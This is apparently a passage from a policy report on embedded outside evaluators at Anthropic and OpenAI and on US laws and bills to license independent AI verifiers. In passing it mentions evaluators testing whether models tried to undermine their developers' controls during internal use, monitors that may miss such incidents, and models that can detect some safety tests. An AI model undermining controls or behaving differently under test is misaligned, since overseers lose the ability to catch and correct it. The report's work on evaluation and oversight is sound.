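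Security is also a real concern. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its paid access to public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses. These incidents are a good reason to require evaluators to work in the company's offices and on its equipment, as METR does at Anthropic and Transluce does at OpenAI. But they don't justify requiring evaluators who already work on site to get permission to talk to an engineer.

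OpenAI also told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and that no standard exists for embedded evaluations. The second statement is true only in a narrow sense. The AI Evaluator Forum, which develops common rules for outside evaluators, already had a general standard, AEF-1, which METR used for a report in May 2026 and Transluce will use to document its conditions at OpenAI. In September, two months before OpenAI announced its programme, the Forum also published minimum conditions specifically for embedding, which OpenAI could have used.

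OpenAI's terms look better when compared with those of the recent past. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing their work and to keep the contract's terms confidential, so they could not freely tell readers what they had agreed to. Apollo now has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights to explain its conditions and limits, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

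These rights help readers decide when to trust a report less. For example, a reader who knows that OpenAI withheld its training data can treat Apollo's conclusions about training with caution. But an evaluator that reports a gap in its evidence still has that gap, as METR's November study of Anthropic showed.

### What evaluators should try to establish

The evaluators disagree about what they should do inside these companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims, including that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use.

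Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that most talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks evaluators should therefore act more like scientists, investigating open questions and publishing as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders could then judge whether an evaluator was competent, and a company would find it harder to hire a friendly one without being noticed.

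Apollo's four claims are more precise than most, and a single clear incident could refute the one about internal use. Evidence for that claim would be harder to interpret, because monitors that find no incident may have missed one. Cotra's approach handles that uncertainty better, but it depends on publishing the evidence, the point on which the companies have been least willing to compromise.

### Staying on good terms

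METR has described the pressure on it more candidly than most of its critics have. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR examined internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies could veto the report, and they received a draft a week before publication for information only. But any company could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved the use of its private information.

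METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and that this had affected the project. It offered the silent exit for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

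A careful evaluator should leave out claims it cannot defend, whoever they are about, so METR's other admissions matter more. The option to withdraw silently could have made the industry look safer than it was, since the company with the most to hide had the best reason to use it. Comparisons between companies would have been valuable to customers and regulators, and a government inspector would have had less reason to avoid them. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it changed one to please a company. Even so, its choices show a mild form of capture, in which an inspector reports truthfully but avoids some conflicts so that companies will invite it back.

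In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

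The objection about staff numbers is probably right that six people cannot follow everything that happens in a company the size of Anthropic. The FAA's 45-person office overseeing Boeing could not keep up with one manufacturer. Six people could still examine a few important claims well. The social ties are a weakness, but METR's public criticism of Anthropic is evidence that they have not made METR docile. METR's lack of authority is the hardest problem to remedy, because METR cannot change it by acting professionally.

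### The Forum's minimum conditions

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms meet unevenly.

The first is independence. Evaluators should control their own reports, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR and Transluce largely meet these conditions. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic looks like the kind of business the letter rules out, and Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers is in some tension with the same condition.

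Companies should also embed several organisations with different expertise. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so. The four organisations embedded at OpenAI have clearly distinct tasks, but this leaves few chances for two of them to check the same thing and disagree.

On transparency, the Forum wants evaluators to have direct access to company boards, which Transluce has through the committee. It would allow redactions only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's ban on publishing anything about internal models seems too broad to meet that standard. Anthropic's heavy redactions in November are harder to judge, because a company could argue that withholding ways to speed up AI development protects both intellectual property and public safety. The Forum's exceptions may therefore permit the redactions that did most to prevent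 outsiders from checking METR's work.

The fourth condition is protection from retaliation. The letter mentions lawsuits and loss of funding but not loss of access, which METR's account suggests is the more serious threat to METR.

The last condition is access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting it. OpenAI's agreements fall well short, but the evaluators accepted them. Three of Transluce's leaders, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced a pilot that did not meet the letter's standard. Transluce was open about this, and a limited look at OpenAI's tests is better than none. But the pilot shows how little bargaining power evaluators have when the alternative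 to a poor offer is no access.

### How METR differs from a bank examiner

Amodei wrote that embedding had a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks, though the examiners' legal position is very different from METR's.

| | Resident examiners at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic |
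|---|---|---|
| Who sends them | A government agency | METR, at Anthropic's invitation |
| Can the company refuse? | No, and corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime | Yes |
| Power to question staff | Can examine officers under oath | None in law |
| Who pays | The bank, through compulsory fees to the agency | METR, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models |
| Who sees the findings | Mainly the agency and the bank | The public, subject to redactions |
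| After a bad finding | The agency can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | METR can criticise the company in public |

METR has two advantages over bank examiners. It takes no money from the company it examines, and it publishes its conclusions, whereas bank examination reports are normally secret. But secrecy does less harm in banking, because the agency that reads the report can act on it. If METR found that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment, it could tell the public and hope that customers, investors or legislators would respond.

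Anthropic pays METR nothing, but it can choose its evaluators, negotiate their access and decline to have them back, none of which a bank can do with the examiners it funds. Amodei's comparison between the two describes where the evaluators sit fairly well, but not what they can do. Only legislation could give private evaluators powers like an examiner's, and some proposals to license AI verifiers would grant some of those powers.

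Even supervisors with those powers may not use them in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

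## Proposals to license private verifiers of AI

METR can examine Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees. Several American laws and bills would license private evaluators, and one federal bill would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed evaluator and give it access to their records. Legislators call a licensed evaluator an independent verification organization (IVO).

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets the safety outcomes that AI systems must achieve, and licensed private organisations compete to check whether systems achieve them. Developers volunteer for the check to gain customers' trust and a clearer legal position. Fathom has promoted this model for two years and sponsored California's law, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*,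 so its account is an advocate's. The actual laws also differ from the model, because legislators have mostly left the verifiers to define the outcomes.

The idea goes back at least to 2023. Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, traces it to a proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed giving developers a strong incentive to take part: protection from lawsuits if a licensed private body certified them. They would lose that protection if the government revoked the body's licence for negligence. *Liability for misuse of models* discusses this incentive.

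### How California's bill lost its legal shield

In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813. His office said that the bill's standards would be voluntary and that developers who met them would be eligible for legal protections. Legislators then weakened those protections in stages.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot is certified, but it tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not, and the customer is poisoned. In March 2025 the bill gave certified systems immunity from civil lawsuits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), so the customer might have received no compensation. By May the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), so a court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable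 care unless the customer proved otherwise.

The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much milder. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, under which an audit is relevant to the customer's lawsuit but does not decide it. This is better for the customer because, with immunity, a careless certificate would have kept a dangerous chatbot online and left its victims without a claim.

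But the change also removed the main reason to volunteer. No company in California has to hire a verifier, and one that does gets only a piece of evidence and perhaps good publicity. American hospitals, by contrast, seek accreditation because it can give them deemed status, which brings Medicare payments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the law was a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

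The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating verifiers and its procedures for suspending them. A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but not on what it found. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

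### Connecticut's pilot

Virginia was the first state to legislate on the model, according to Fathom, when it ordered a study in April 2026. In May, the Connecticut General Assembly went further with *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), which creates a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers.

Under the Act, each applicant proposes which risks it will check, how to measure them and what level of risk is acceptable, although Fathom describes the system as one in which the state sets safety outcomes. The department can reject a weak proposal, and it agrees the scope and minimum standards with each verifier it approves. Even so, one verifier might accept one dangerous answer from a medicine chatbot in 1,000 conversations, while another might accept only one in 10,000, and the pharmacy chain could choose between them.

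A verified developer can use its status as evidence when a private person sues over an injury or property damage, but only for harms within the verifier's approved scope. It cannot use this evidence against the state's attorney general or a state agency. It loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction that the verifier required. The rule on corrections gives verifiers some power, but only over developers that want to keep the evidence available.

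The department may remove a verifier if a model it verified causes the type of harm it checked for, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in its methods. This ties approval to what happens to the public instead of to the verifier's paperwork. But it will work slowly for rare harms, and the department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after the pilot starts.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

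In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill for comment that would have made verification compulsory for large developers (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to retain a verifier licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. State and federal attorneys general could have asked a court to stop violations.

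The draft would also have overridden for three years state laws aimed at the development of AI models. King reports that more than 200 state legislators signed a letter against this. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

This bill would require a licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a critique from the Canary Institute, estimates that roughly five companies meet both thresholds. Somewhat smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety policies. King points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion and still not need a licensed verifier if it had nothing to sell yet.

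The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months it would send a report to the developer and to the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, including its use inside the company. (The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.)

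These terms would solve some of METR's problems at Anthropic. A developer could still remove trade secrets and dangerous details from the public version of a report, but Commerce could read the full version and rule that a redaction was too broad. If these terms had applied to METR's November study, Commerce could have checked the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

The table compares the two state laws with the bill.

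| | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 | Law, with the pilot starting in July 2027 | Bill, in a House committee in September 2026 |
| Who must take part | Nobody | Nobody | About five developers |
| Who licenses verifiers | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection | A new under secretary at the Commerce Department |
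| Who selects the verifier | The company | The company | The developer |
| Who pays | The company may | Left open | Left open, but presumably the developer |
| May companies shop around? | Yes | Yes, among up to five | Yes, among licensed verifiers |
| Who checks the verifier | The agency | The department, with a university institute evaluating the pilot | The under secretary, while GAO reports yearly on the market |
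| Legal value of a pass | The audit is relevant evidence | Evidence in some private lawsuits | No protection for the developer |
| Who can stop a deployment | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law | The Secretary of Commerce |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

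If passed, the FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. SB 813 is not listed and would probably survive because it does not require developers to do anything.

### Who checks the verifiers

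The bill requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. The verifier can keep its licence only if it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

Commerce could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. No other proposal comes closer to the validation surveys of American hospitals. But the bill does not require Commerce to order these reassessments regularly, to use a different verifier or to publish how often the two assessments disagreed. Without those requirements, nobody could calculate a disparity rate for AI verifiers.

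*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act provides no funding for the office that would license and supervise verifiers. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The bill also leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could confidentially report an incident to Commerce, but would have no new protection against being fired for it.

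The bill protects verifiers much better than whistleblowers. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier that assessed it only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. One argument for this immunity is that a small nonprofit could not insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. But the immunity would also remove a reason for verifiers to be careful, because they would not be liable for negligence, which a Paris court found in TÜV's case.

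Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The FRONTIER Act leaves this to regulations that Commerce may choose to write.

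### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Both companies published policy proposals in mid-2026. Fathom's comparison is useful, although Fathom favours the proposals closest to its own. Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and called for licensed evaluators, paid from a common pool, with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. It wanted CAISI to set the safety outcomes. It also argued that the government should be able to block or deter a model's release if an outside assessment found the risk unacceptable.

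OpenAI's plan would have let each developer hire its own auditor, who would not have needed a government licence. CAISI would have set the methods for audits, but not the level of safety that a model had to reach, and the government could only have advised against a release. The plan protected developers from liability less than California's first draft did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's plan included liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, but stated this as a single principle and left the details to legislators.

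Anthropic's plan would do more to protect evaluators' independence, because paying them from a common pool would make their income depend less on the developers they evaluate. However, the Gujarat trial did not test central payment on its own.

OpenAI has since backed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill goes further than OpenAI's own plan, since it would let the Commerce Department suspend a model. It also goes further than the terms OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators in November, because a verifier could speak to any staff it reasonably needed to, not just to a list of approved contacts like Apollo's. OpenAI could offer the bill's terms without waiting for Congress.

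### AI Assurance Levels

A licence would show that the government considers a verifier competent, but not how much the verifier could check in a particular case. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to convey this. The levels run from time-limited audits to continuous verification meant to withstand deception.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader could conclude | Possible in January 2026? |
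|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | The system had certain properties when tested, if the company's information was right | Yes, as the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company | The company's overall handling of risk is sound or unsound, though it could still have deceived the auditor | A near-term goal for leading developers |
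| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Much the same, with more confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with methods that can withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could find a developer dangerous, and that finding would deserve more confidence than a reassuring one from an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

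This scale also shows a limit of the FRONTIER Act, which would require a verifier's lead assessor to certify that each report was accurate and left out nothing material. Since nobody can yet rule out serious deception by a developer, the certification would be only as reliable as the information the developer supplied.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Similarly, if a verifier concluded that a new ability or a change to the model had made an earlier approval invalid, the bill would require it to report that conclusion within seven days.

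Fathom says that verifiers under the June draft would have to examine the models themselves, in an "independent crash-test of the product". Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers assess a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and remedies, and they get access to systems, but the act does not expressly require them to run their own tests. Commerce could add that requirement when it writes the rules. Otherwise a verifier might mostly review procedures, as TÜV did at PIP.

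### The case for competing verifiers

A law that listed today's safety tests would soon be out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier proposes its own methods and loses its licence if they become obsolete. Rival verifiers might also try different tests, which is useful while nobody knows which tests work best and models can detect some of them.

King argues that a market would lead insurance specialists, engineers from AI companies and experts from government AI institutes to start new firms. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, makes a similar argument, calling private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private verifiers could also pay more than the federal salary scale allows, in a field where AI companies compete for the same few people.

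But the June draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts above that scale and raised its budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, so Congress can close some of the gap. The argument from flexibility is stronger, because even a public agency with well-paid staff would have to follow federal procedures to change a binding rule.

### What competition would reward

King expects reputation to keep verifiers honest, because no developer wants one known to be slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer might welcome a verifier that was quick, competent, cheap and lenient. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency only if Commerce can detect it.

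Sending reports straight to Commerce would stop a developer from hiding a bad report and buying a better one, but the developer could still choose a lenient verifier at the start or replace a strict one later. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, considers the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks both truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events they describe.

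The standard would leave plenty of room for leniency. Under the bill, protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is likely to save 1,000 lives through medical research, but might cause a disaster that kills a million people. If the probability of the disaster is one in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 lives and the model passes:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

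If the probability is one in 500, the expected loss is 2,000 lives and the model fails:

1,000,000 × 1/500 = 2,000

There is no settled method for distinguishing these two probabilities for a new AI model. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and the developer would have good reason to hire the more optimistic one.

The market would also be tiny. Even a verifier that worked equally for all five of the largest developers would get 20 per cent of its income from each, which is above the usual caps in other professions. Five customers cannot support many verifiers. If there were only two and Commerce revoked the licence of one, the other might not have enough staff to take over its clients, so Commerce might hesitate to revoke a licence. The duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after Commerce had licensed the first one with capacity to take on a client.

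Fathom partly concedes this. It thinks verification should be compulsory where the danger is catastrophic, but that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary checks on everyday harms. Such a market would suit medical chatbots, which have many makers and could have many competent testers.

The government could verify the handful of frontier AI companies itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five such developers, this might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that government examiners test models and inspect every covered developer from the outset. Licensed private verifiers could add to this work later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. The government would have to hire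 scarce experts for the tests and inspections, but it would need some of the same experts to license private verifiers and notice when one was too lenient.
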